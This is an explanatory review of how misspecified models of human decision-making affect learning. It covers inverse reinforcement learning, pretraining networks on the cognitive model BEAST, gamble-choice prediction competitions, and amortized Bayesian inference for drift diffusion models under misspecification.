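# Learning about people from a wrong model of how they decide

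## What does it mean for a model of human behaviour to be wrong?

A human model is a set of assumptions about how a person's situation and preferences produce their behaviour. Economists and psychologists have used such models for decades to explain how people buy, save and gamble. AI researchers now use them too, because many AI systems have to learn about people, and datasets on real people are expensive to collect and often small. All of these models simplify. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that nobody can realistically build one without error, because the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is so complicated. How much an error matters depends a good deal on what the model is used for.

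One job of a human model is to generate behaviour. Researchers give the model a situation, get back an artificial choice, and train another system on many such choices. A model used this way is called a simulator. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) used a cognitive model as their simulator in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. A cognitive model is a human model that psychologists or economists build from a theory of decision-making. Newer simulators are often language models playing a person. Developers have them chat with an AI assistant during its training because access to real users is limited. The choice of simulator then determines which kinds of user behaviour the assistant encounters, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out.

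The other job is to run the model backwards, from behaviour to preferences. Robots that work beside people have to do both, inferring what a person wants and then predicting their next movement. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) note in *LESS is More* that both steps require a model of how people behave given their intent. Backward inference can go wrong in ordinary situations. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. If the human model assumes that people have full knowledge of their surroundings, we would infer that this person wanted something like a walk, not a drink.

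### Rewards, policies and noisy choices

A reward function describes what a person wants by assigning a number to each situation or step. For a commuter, it might give 10 points for arriving on time and subtract one for every minute in the rain. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The commuter's policy might be to cycle nine times in ten on dry days and nearly always take the bus on wet days. Anyone who watches her long enough can estimate her policy, but they can't observe her reward function directly.

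Rewards often come later than the actions that earn them, so most models include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a dinner worth 10 points tonight is worth 9 tomorrow and 8.1 the day after.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In Steinhardt and Evans's driving example, the data are a car's positions and an expert driver's control signals, and the task is to find a reward function that accounts for them, perhaps one with a large penalty for near misses and a small one for going slowly.

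Real drivers are not optimal, so IRL usually relies on a looser assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions exponentially more often. In symbols, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(V(a)/T) / Σ exp(V(b)/T)

Here V(a) is the value of the action (its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows), the sum runs over every available action b, and T is the temperature, which sets how noisy the person is. With only two actions the formula reduces to a logistic curve in the difference between their values:

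P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(a) − V(b))/T))

If cycling is worth 3 points to the commuter and the bus 2, she cycles on 73% of days at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.25, and 52% at 10, which is close to a coin toss. Many authors write β for 1/T and call it the rationality parameter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choices in the model are completely random when β is zero and become perfectly optimal as β goes to infinity.

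### Noise, a wrong number and a wrong form

The statistician Tony O'Hagan has a compact way of separating the faults. In the notation of O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, slightly simplified, an observation made in situation x is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the model, θ stands for its parameters, ε is random noise and δ is the discrepancy, the gap between model and reality that remains even when θ has its true value.

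Noise is the mildest of these, and a model that includes the right amount of it is not wrong. Nobody can say whether the commuter will cycle next Tuesday, but over 1,000 days her share of cycling days will be within a few points of 73%. Noise limits how well anyone can predict a single choice, but it averages out over many.

The danger is in treating systematic errors as noise. Developers commonly train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), usually applying the logistic curve above with one fixed β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random error, whereas cognitive biases push many people in the same direction. Their example is the Linda problem. Told about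 an outspoken former philosophy student with a record of activism, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, though the first cannot be more probable than the second. Because most people make this mistake, asking more of them would reinforce it rather than average it out.

A wrong parameter value is a different kind of error, in which the model has the right form but the wrong number, such as a temperature of 1 for a commuter whose real temperature is 0.25. This error shows up quickly in observations. If she cycles twenty days in a row, a model with a temperature of 1 gives that streak a probability of about 1 in 500, and anyone refitting the model will lower the temperature.

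When a model's structure is wrong, correcting a parameter value won't fix it. Bobu and colleagues measured a clear example by asking crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk to pick a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a route to the left and an equally long route to the right (plus an obviously bad one through the obstacle, as an attention check), and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left-hand route and three near-identical routes on the right. Under Boltzmann rationality, each added route takes its own share of the choices, so the predicted share going left falls to 23%, but 41% of the group went left.

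Changing the temperature can't correct that prediction. The choices of the group with two good routes imply roughly even odds between the left route and any one right route, and the Boltzmann formula keeps those odds the same whatever other routes are available. The researchers' own model, which counts similar routes partly as one option, predicted 47.5%. Only 37 people faced three right-hand routes, so the 41% is a rough figure, but its difference from 23% was statistically significant, unlike its difference from 47.5%.

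A statistician would call the Boltzmann model misspecified here because no setting of its parameters makes it match real behaviour. Geyer (2003) defines the word this way in *The Sandwich Estimator*, for cases where the true distribution of the data is not in the model. Skalse and Abate use it more broadly, for any difference between the assumed rule linking preferences to behaviour and the true one, so a wrong discount factor also counts. In practice, a wrong discount factor can fit Geyer's definition too, because an engineer who fixes it at 0.99 instead of estimating it from the data makes it part of the model's structure.

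### Why more data does not rescue a misspecified model

Many IRL methods choose their parameters by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the observed behaviour most probable. When the model is right, the estimate approaches the true values as data accumulate. The econometrician Halbert White, building on earlier work by Robert Berk and Peter Huber, showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that the estimate still converges when the model is wrong, but to the member of the assumed family closest to the truth.

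"Closest" has a precise meaning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For a true distribution g and a model f it is

D(g‖f) = Σ g(x) log( g(x) / f(x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and a model f is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, and it grows fast when f gives a small probability to things that happen often. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) use it in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* to measure the error in a human model, by comparing the policy a person follows with the assumed one.

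The argument for White's result is short, and Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives it in a few lines. Maximum likelihood looks for the θ with the highest average of log f(x; θ) over the data. With enough data that average approaches its expected value under the true distribution, which one can rewrite as

E[log f(x; θ)] = E[log g(x)] − D(g‖f)

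Since E[log g(x)] does not depend on θ, the θ with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence. More data make the average more exact but do not add members to the family.

A learner with a wrong model can become very confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a waiter assumes that a regular customer orders fish either nine times in ten or five times in ten, when the true rate is seven in ten. After 100 dinners, 70 of them fish, the evidence favours "five in ten" by about 1,260 to 1. After 200 dinners in the same proportion, the ratio is about 1.6 million to 1. Both guesses are off by twenty points, but "nine in ten" gives the other dishes only a 10% chance when they make up 30% of the orders, and KL divergence weights that kind of error heavily. The waiter's Bayesian updating does not prevent this error. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*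 (2017) sets out the conditions under which Bayesian and maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the same KL-closest point.

O'Hagan's example is a machine that turns effort into work. Its true efficiency is 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction reduces the output more as effort rises, so the true relationship is a curve. He fitted a straight line through the origin. With 11 observations at low to moderate effort, the estimated efficiency was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012, and with infinitely many it would converge to 0.565. The true value was three standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and more than six after 91. The limit also depends on the range of effort observed, since the same fit converges to 0.529 at higher levels of effort.

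Some of the numbers in a misspecified model may still be right. White writes that the estimator may or may not be consistent for the particular parameters of interest, and nothing in the fitting procedure guarantees that it will be.

A large neural network can fit almost any pattern of choices, so it can avoid the limits of a narrow family of models, but this helps only if the choices it learns from were made by people. Bourgin and colleagues had human data on just 90 choice problems from a prediction contest. They generated roughly 100,000 more problems and used BEAST, a cognitive model of how people choose between gambles, to produce the answers. They note that at this stage the network is learning to approximate the cognitive model, not human decisions. Training on a million more such problems would bring the network closer to BEAST, but its error in predicting real people would level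 off at BEAST's own error. The network is trained on real human choices only during fine-tuning, when its training continues on a smaller set of them.

### A gamble with a wrong simulator

Bourgin and colleagues open with a choice between a 50/50 chance of winning or losing $100 and a certain $0. Both options are worth $0 on average, but most people take the certain $0. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of such choices, holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

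A slightly altered gamble, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, offers even chances of winning $110 or losing $100. Anyone may decline it. A simulator assumes that people weigh the expected value, which is +$5 (half of $110 minus half of $100), and that their choices follow the logistic curve with a temperature of $20. It predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−5/20)), or 56%, of people will accept.

Real people in this example have the same amount of noise but weigh losses 1.2 times as heavily as gains. To them the gamble is worth half of $110 minus half of $120, or −$5, and 44% accept it.

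The error is structural because the simulator has no parameter for losses. It can adjust only the temperature, and as long as it values the gamble at +$5, it predicts a share above one half at every temperature. Refitting it to unlimited real choices would drive the temperature towards infinity and the prediction down towards 50%, the closest this family of models can get to the actual share. At its current temperature, the simulator predicts 56%, which is 12 percentage points above the actual 44%.

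## Does training on an imperfect cognitive model still help predict real people?

A simulator that misses by 12 percentage points can still be worth training on, because cognitive models are much closer to human behaviour than an untrained neural network is, and psychologists rarely have enough data for the network to close that gap. Bourgin and colleagues therefore pretrained their network on BEAST's predictions before fine-tuning it on human choices. They called the pretrained network a cognitive model prior, by analogy with a prior belief in Bayesian statistics, because pretraining determines what the network predicts before it is trained on any human choices.

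### How BEAST predicts a choice

BEAST is short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. Ido Erev and colleagues introduced it as the baseline for a choice prediction competition in 2015. A person in BEAST compares two gambles by their expected values, but a handful of imagined outcomes also sways the decision. The person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

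BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, ST is the average of the imagined outcomes, and e is normally distributed noise. Prospect theory explains biases as distortions of values and probabilities. In BEAST, the biases come from how people imagine outcomes, and *How Many Mechanisms* (2026) lists four "sampling tools" for imagining them: unbiased, equal weighting, sign and contingent pessimism.

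Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, give an example of the kind of problem involved. People choose between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of $31.70, so the first bracket favours it by $4.70. The sampling tools pull in different directions:

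- Unbiased sampling draws outcomes at their true probabilities. Someone who imagines only two outcomes will get $25 both times in 81% of cases, and the gamble then looks worse than the certain $27. This tool accounts for people's tendency to avoid immediate regret.
- Equal weighting treats $25 and $92 as equally likely, which raises the gamble's apparent value to $58.50.
- The sign tool registers only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, so the two options look the same.
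- Pessimism assumes the worst outcome, $25, and favours the certain $27.

To predict what share of people will choose a gamble, BEAST simulates 4,000 people who differ in six properties, including how much noise affects their choices, how many outcomes they imagine and how often they use each tool. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, the ranges of those properties were chosen to best fit the human choices in the competition's training set. BEAST's simulated answers therefore already contain some information about real people.

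### Two prediction competitions

Entrants in the 2015 competition and its 2018 successor had to predict people's choices in problems the entrants had never seen. Participants faced each pair of gambles 25 times, in five blocks of five. From the second block on, they learned after every choice what both options had paid. The organisers, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* that the 2018 data covered 270 problems and 694,500 decisions by 926 people. A network trained on such data gets far fewer examples, because each example is the average share of choices that went to one option in one block of a problem. The 90 problems from 2015 came to 450 examples.

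Bourgin and colleagues simulated 100,000 problems for the 2015 competition and 85,000 for the 2018 one. They removed duplicates and any problems that appeared in the competitions, then used each year's version of BEAST to predict choices for that year's problems. Their small network had three layers of 200, 275 and 100 units, and its only inputs were the numbers describing the two gambles and the block.

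During fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, large training steps can erase what a network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers therefore lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the network's weights, from their usual 0.001 to 0.000001, and found that the network kept what it had learned from BEAST.

The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) on the test problems, multiplied by 100. A value of 1 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

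| Model | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human data only | 7.39 | – |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The network trained only on human data typically missed by 27 points. That is hardly better than always answering 50%, which would typically miss by about 29 points if the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Pretraining and fine-tuning reduced the typical miss to 7 points. BEAST itself typically missed by 10, so fine-tuning on human choices from 90 problems removed almost half of BEAST's squared error.

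Bourgin and colleagues' 2018 result reduced error by 31% compared with BEAST, the competition's theoretical baseline. They describe the improvement over that baseline as 16%, but 16% is the improvement over the competition's winner, from an error of 0.57 to 0.48.

The winner, built by the same five researchers, combined theory and machine learning, with BEAST's predictions among its inputs. Only one of the 20 models submitted that year used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. But the test set had only 60 problems, and Plonsky and colleagues could not show statistically that the winner was better than 14 of the other submissions. The pretrained network also came after the test answers were public. Bourgin and colleagues warn that researchers often end up tuning their models to published test sets, which is partly why they wanted a larger dataset.

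### What happens as human data accumulate

The larger dataset is choices13k, which has 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 problems. Bourgin and colleagues collected it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with an average of 16 people per problem and two blocks of choices instead of five. They trained the same network on growing portions of 80% of the problems (about 10,400), starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on BEAST, and measured the error on the other 20%. They repeated the procedure ten times.

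With 1% of the training set (about 104 problems), the pretrained network had an MSE of 0.016 and the network without pretraining had an MSE of 0.039, which correspond to typical errors of 13 and 20 percentage points. With 4% (about 416 problems), the pretrained network reached 0.0138. The best of the other kinds of algorithm tested, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), reached only 0.0141 with the whole training set.

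After that the two networks drew together:

| Share of training set | Problems (approx.) | Reduction in MSE from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With all the data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so the pretrained network no longer had an advantage. This was true even though its pretraining had probably included the test problems, but never with human answers, since the problems in choices13k came from the 100,000 for which BEAST had generated answers.

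The benefit fades because pretraining changes only the network's starting weights. Both networks have the same structure, so either can learn the same patterns from enough human choices, and the starting weights matter less as training goes on. Bayesian updating works in a similar way when the learner has ruled nothing out. Suppose a waiter thinks any rate of fish orders is possible, and starts as if he had already seen ten dinners, five of them fish. The customer actually orders fish seven times in ten. After ten real dinners in that proportion, the waiter's estimate is 60%, after 100 it is 68.2%, and after 1,000 it is 69.8%, so the error in his initial belief eventually stops mattering. The waiter who considered only "nine in ten" and "five in ten" could never reach 70%, because he had ruled that rate out from the start.

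Noise also limits how far either network can improve. If half of all people would choose a gamble and 16 people each choose once, the observed share will typically be 12.5 points off, which is an MSE of 0.0156 even for someone who knows the true share. In choices13k, people chose repeatedly, which reduces this error by an amount that depends on how consistent they are. Some of the remaining 0.0095 is noise that a better simulator could not remove.

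With the full dataset, pretraining's one remaining advantage was faster training. The pretrained network needed fewer passes through the data, which mattered to researchers who had tried about 20,000 combinations of settings.

### How good does the cognitive model have to be?

Bourgin and colleagues varied the amount of human data but not the quality of the simulator. They always used BEAST, the strongest theory in the 2015 competition, where no prospect theory model reached the top ten. They ask whether prospect theory would have been enough, or even expected utility theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average subjective value. Knowing this would help researchers decide how much work to put into a theory before using it to train a network.

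Plonsky and colleagues did vary the theory, though they used it as an input rather than for pretraining. Using choices that people in the 2018 competition made without feedback, they trained a random forest on 182 problems and tested it on 48 others. The forest received the numbers describing each problem and the prediction of one theory. The MSEs below are not multiplied by 100.

| Theory | Theory alone | Theory as an input to the forest |
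|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

In decision by sampling, people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they have in mind. In the priority heuristic, they compare gambles one feature at a time and never trade one feature off against another.

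The quality of the theory mattered. With prospect theory as the input, the forest's error was about twice what it was with BEAST. But a theory's own error was a poor guide to how much it helped the forest. Prospect theory without noise predicts that everyone will pick the same gamble, so it forecasts the share of people choosing each gamble very poorly, yet the forest predicted nearly as well with it as with the noisy version.

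Plonsky and colleagues explain the reason in a footnote. A theory is useful to a tree-based algorithm if it separates problems that people answer differently, even if its numbers are wrong. If BEAST's predictions were inverted, so that 80% became 20%, they would be just as useful to the forest, because it can learn to flip them back. A network pretrained on inverted predictions would presumably do worse at first, since it would need human data to unlearn them. Their comparison also doesn't include a forest with no theory, so it can't show whether the priority heuristic helped.

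Another advantage of using a theory as an input, rather than for pretraining, is that later training can't overwrite it. In the journal version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that their 2018 winner, now called BEAST-GB, predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. They conclude that theory can help even where data are plentiful and the theory alone does badly. The fading benefit on choices13k may therefore be due more to pretraining than to any lack of value in psychological theory.

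*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) provides evidence on pretraining itself. It applies the two-stage method to four tasks in which people learn a concept from a few examples. In one, the number game, people see numbers from a hidden program, such as 60, 80, 10 and 30, and judge which others it might produce. The simulator was a Bayesian model that weighs 5,084 hypotheses, including "multiples of 10" and "numbers between 50 and 60". The researchers trained a network on 100,000 simulated rounds, fine-tuned it on human answers to 178 sets of numbers, and tested it on 51 other sets.

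| Training | Typical miss (percentage points) | Correlation with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers only | 31 | 0.65 |
| Human answers only | 22 | 0.54 |
| Simulated, then human answers | 15 | 0.81 |

The simulator predicted people's answers less accurately than a network trained only on the human data, but pretraining on it still reduced the final error by almost a third. The correlations suggest that pretraining helped because the simulator was better at predicting which numbers people would favour than how many people would say yes. Fine-tuning could correct its frequent errors in the second. In the other three tasks, the network with both stages of training also predicted held-out human answers better than the networks with only one.

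One of the simulator's errors was to overrate the pattern "multiples of 6". Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model put a probability of 0.53 on it, though most people miss this pattern or find it unconvincing. Lake and colleagues tried refitting the prior probability of every hypothesis to human answers, but the model's typical error stayed at 30 points. It fell to 17 when they also let each hypothesis assign any probability to any number, which took 518,569 adjustable parameters. The fine-tuned network was still more accurate.

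A cognitive model can also be unsuited to a task. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) had people choose between gambles described in words, without any amounts or probabilities. One option was described as consistent but unable to offer any surprisingly high reward. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 900 such problems, predicted choices with a mean squared error of 0.0121. Training it first on 20,000 numerical gambles with answers from the cognitive model BEAST gave an error of 0.0123. Training it first on 935 numerical gambles from choices13k with real human answers reduced the error to 0.0110.

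The test set had only 100 problems, so a difference of 0.0002 means little, and BEAST probably did no real harm. But it didn't help either, and fewer than a thousand problems with human answers helped more than the 20,000 simulated ones did. BEAST is a theory about numbers, and these participants weren't given any. GPT-4o had also learned a lot from human writing before the experiment began, so it needed a prior less than Bourgin's small network did.

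### Training on arithmetic and on perfect rationality

A network can also learn something useful about human choices from training data that contain no psychology. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small language model called Arithmetic-GPT on a million equations such as 0.5*100=+50, the kind of calculation needed to find an expected value. They then froze the network and extracted its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent expressions, for each of two gambles and for the difference between them. They used human data only in the last step, when they fitted a regression from the embeddings to the share of people choosing each gamble.

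On choices13k problems held out from the fit, this regression explained 57.7% of the variation in human choices. With embeddings from an untrained network it explained 33.1%, and a network trained directly on human choices explained 62.3%. When the researchers removed the answers from the equations and randomised the plus and minus signs, the regression explained only 38.5%, so the arithmetic had to be meaningful. Training on ten thousand equations worked as well as training on a million.

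The researchers also tried to make the equations resemble everyday life, where small sums are more common than large ones and people mention probabilities near 0 or 1 more often than those in between. This raised the figure only slightly, from 56.4% to 57.7%.

Arithmetic-GPT's lead over prospect theory is smaller than the main results suggest. In a comparison without held-out problems, its embeddings explained 70.8% of the variation and prospect theory explained 51.5%. But the regression on the embeddings had 960 input values, and its score fell by 13 points on new problems. Prospect theory has only a few parameters, so its score would probably change little, and the real gap is probably closer to 6 points than 19.

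These results partly answer Bourgin and colleagues' question about simpler theories. A network that has learned only to calculate expected values contains much of the information needed to predict people's choices, but human data are needed to show how those choices depend on it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths did not compare arithmetic with BEAST as a starting point for the same network, so it is still unclear how much the psychology in BEAST adds.

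Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested what happens when a language model learns to assume that people always choose the option with the highest expected value, which is different from learning to calculate expected values. In their main experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B reasoned step by step about problems from choices13k and then predicted the share of people choosing each option. They rewarded it based on how close it came to the real share. Training cut its mean squared error on new problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, and its reasoning referred mostly to expected value and risk aversion.

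A control experiment replaced the human choices with those of an expected-value maximiser. All of the simulated people chose the option with the higher expected value, and they split evenly when the two options were equal. The model soon learned to reason by comparing expected values. The phrase "all-or-nothing thinking", a fair description of the artificial data, also began to appear in its output. Risk aversion still came up occasionally, perhaps because the prompt was still about people.

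The same happened when the researchers made up data in which people followed a stranger rule, preferring whichever gamble had fewer possible outcomes regardless of the amounts. The model's reward climbed towards 0.97 out of 1. Qwen's considerable prior knowledge of psychology did little to stop it from learning false accounts of how people choose.

They did not then test these models on real choices or try to correct them with human data. An expected-value maximiser would be a much worse simulator than BEAST. All of its simulated people would accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, compared with 44% of the people in the earlier example.

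## Is a noisy simulator less harmful than a systematically wrong one?

An expected-value maximiser is a poor simulator partly because its choices contain no noise. Too much noise can also be harmful, depending on whether it affects only the simulated answers or the decisions behind them.

### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Consider again the logistic curve for the share of people who accept a gamble, with the temperature as its only parameter. For the real people in this example, the temperature is $20. Suppose a simulator uses exactly this curve but adds an independent random error to every answer. A network that learns from these answers by minimising squared error has an expected loss of

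E[(f − y)²] = (f − p − b)² + σ²

where f is the network's prediction, y is a simulated answer, p is the real share, b is the average error in the simulated answers and σ² is the variance of the errors around that average. The network can't reduce σ², so it does best by predicting p + b. If the errors average zero, that is the real share. When single answers are typically 10 percentage points off, the average of 100 is typically 1 point off, and the average of 10,000 is 0.1 points off. If b isn't zero, more simulations only bring the network closer to the wrong number.

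A wrong temperature causes this kind of lasting error, even though temperature measures noise. The table shows what a network would learn from unlimited answers by three simulators: one with random errors in its answers, one with a temperature of $40, and one that overvalues every gamble by $10.

| Value of gamble to real people | Real share accepting | Random errors in answers | Temperature of $40 | Values $10 too high |
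|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$20 | 27% | 27% | 38% | 38% |
| $0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| $20 | 73% | 73% | 62% | 82% |
| $60 | 95% | 95% | 82% | 97% |

Random errors in the valuations would also do lasting damage. Suppose half of the simulated people overvalue a $20 gamble by $40 and the other half undervalue it by $40. The errors average zero, but 95% of the first group and 27% of the second accept the gamble, so 61% accept overall, instead of the 73% who would accept without the errors. The overall rate changes because the probability of accepting does not rise in a straight line with perceived value.

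Too high a temperature pulls every predicted share towards 50% but never changes which option most people are predicted to prefer. The $10 overvaluation changes the predicted preference for any gamble worth between −$10 and $0. For a gamble worth −$20, both simulators predict 38%, so data on that gamble alone could not show which error was responsible.

### Estimating a person from simulations alone

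Bourgin and colleagues could correct either kind of error because they fine-tuned their network on human choices. The damage is easier to measure without that step, as in amortized Bayesian inference, where researchers train a network only on simulations and then use it to estimate a person's cognitive parameters from real responses. The method is called "amortized" because researchers train the network once, which spreads the computation for training over every later use.

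Much of this work uses the drift diffusion model, a cognitive model of fast choices such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In the model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is the average speed of accumulation, and the boundary separation is the amount of evidence the person requires. Non-decision time is the time taken by everything else, such as seeing the dots and pressing the key.

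Training works as follows:

1. The researchers draw parameter values from a prior distribution and simulate the choices and response times of a person with those values. They repeat this many times.
2. A summary network compresses each simulated data set, whatever its length, into a short list of numbers. When Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, allowed it three numbers, these held nearly the same information as the mean response time, its variance and the share of correct answers.
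3. An inference network takes the summaries and turns random draws from a normal distribution into plausible parameter values. Together these values form a posterior distribution, which shows how likely each value is given the data.
4. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of −log q(θ | s(x)), where θ is the true parameter values, s(x) is the summaries of the simulated data and q is the probability density that the inference network gives to θ.

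When the simulator is right, this works well. On 471 simulated data sets, Wu and colleagues' network had a typical error of 0.113 in the drift rate, compared with 0.115 for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard method, which tests candidate parameter values against each new data set.

The weakness is in the fourth step, which averages only over simulated data. If real responses differ from all the simulated ones, their summaries can fall in a region where training never penalised the inference network for a wrong answer. Training also included no cases where the simulator was wrong and the network should have been less certain, so the network often still reports a narrow range of values.

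When the model is wrong, MCMC also gives wrong answers, but it still computes the posterior that the assumed model implies. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for amortized inference, points out that a network's output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, measured how overconfident such networks can be, though not on human choices. One test used a simulated epidemic in which clinics reported 5% of weekend infections on the following Monday, a delay missing from the training simulations. Averaged over all confidence levels, the network's ranges should have contained the true infection and recovery rates 50% of the time, but they did so about 5% of the time.

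### How much damage a few odd responses do

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, widened the gap between simulation and reality in steps. In a simple task with two unknown averages, they changed the prior or the spread of the observations, or replaced some observations with noise. The network's error generally grew with the gap. A wrong prior caused error even when the rule linking parameters to data was right.

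They then tested the drift diffusion model on simulated people who sometimes lose concentration. In 10% of trials, these people made very fast guesses, very slow responses, or a mix of the two. The table gives the median results for 100 data sets of each kind. Both columns use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples that is close to zero when both come from the same distribution.

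| Odd responses | Network's posterior compared with MCMC | Summaries compared with training simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The MCMC in this comparison also assumed that nobody loses concentration, so the first column measures only the error that the network adds and leaves out any error the two methods share.

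Fast guesses would ordinarily be called noise, but they distort the estimates in a consistent direction. In the drift diffusion model, nobody can respond before the non-decision time is over, so a single response at 0.1 seconds implies a non-decision time below 0.1 seconds. More of every other response time then counts as deliberation, and the person appears to require more evidence than they do. Wu and colleagues found both effects after adding one fast response to data sets of 200 responses. One extreme response in a condition was enough to severely distort their network's estimates, and several responses of 0.01 seconds could produce an impossible negative non-decision time.

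The network causes only part of this. When Wu and colleagues estimated the average of a normal distribution, one outlier shifted the network's answer by exactly as much as it shifted the correct Bayesian answer, because both were calculated on the assumption that there were no outliers.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which three people judged whether patterns of pixels were bright or dark. The participants were told to be fast in about 4,000 trials and accurate in another 4,000. People in a hurry usually settle for less evidence. The network trained on clean simulations did not detect this effect in the raw data, because fast responses had inflated its estimates of boundary separation. A researcher relying on those estimates could have concluded that the instruction to hurry did not make people less cautious.

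A wrong assumption about how people change over time was less harmful. In *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (2022), Schumacher, Köthe and colleagues trained a network on simulated people whose parameters drift gradually from trial to trial. They tested it on 200 data sets of 400 trials from each of four groups. The parameters stayed constant in the first group, fluctuated around a constant in the second, drifted in the third, and jumped three times in the fourth. Just before the fourth group's first jump, the network recovered the parameters very well in all four groups. After each jump, its estimates lagged noticeably because it had been trained on gradual change.

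That check came at a favourable time, when the jumping parameters had been constant for about 100 trials. But the training simulations were also flexible enough to cover much of the data the network was later given. A constant parameter, for example, is just one that drifts very little. The ordinary drift diffusion model, by contrast, cannot produce a response before the non-decision time is over, whatever its settings.

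### What a test on the summaries can and cannot detect

Schmitt and colleagues' test for misspecification needs no knowledge of anyone's true parameters. During training, they add a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution. Afterwards they pass real data through the summary network and compute

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(s, r)]

where s and s′ are summaries of simulated data, r and r′ are summaries of real data, and k is a similarity score that falls with distance. If the real summaries lie somewhere else, similarity within each set is higher than similarity between the sets, and the MMD is large. To decide what counts as large, the researchers compare batches of simulated data with one another and take the value that only 5% of those comparisons exceed.

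In the drift diffusion tests, the MMD ranked the four kinds of data in the same order as the network's error did. But the test can be weak when there are few data sets. When the researchers removed one component from a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, the test detected a mismatch 63% of the time with a single time series and nearly always with five.

The test can detect only errors that change the summaries. In the task with two unknown averages, it missed both the wider spread of the observations than in training and the presence of noise when the network used two summaries. These problems also had little effect on the network's estimates, because the estimates depended on the same two summaries. With four summaries, the test detected both problems, but the estimates had larger errors. A researcher who adds summaries to make the test more sensitive may therefore get a less robust estimator.

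O'Callaghan and colleagues give an example of a harmful error that such a test can miss. They trained networks to estimate a pendulum's frequency and amplitude from simulations without friction, then tested them on pendulums whose swings shrank by almost two thirds over ten seconds. In the summaries, a pendulum with friction looked much like a frictionless one with a smaller amplitude, so the data could look normal even though the simulator was wrong. All six methods they tried were badly overconfident.

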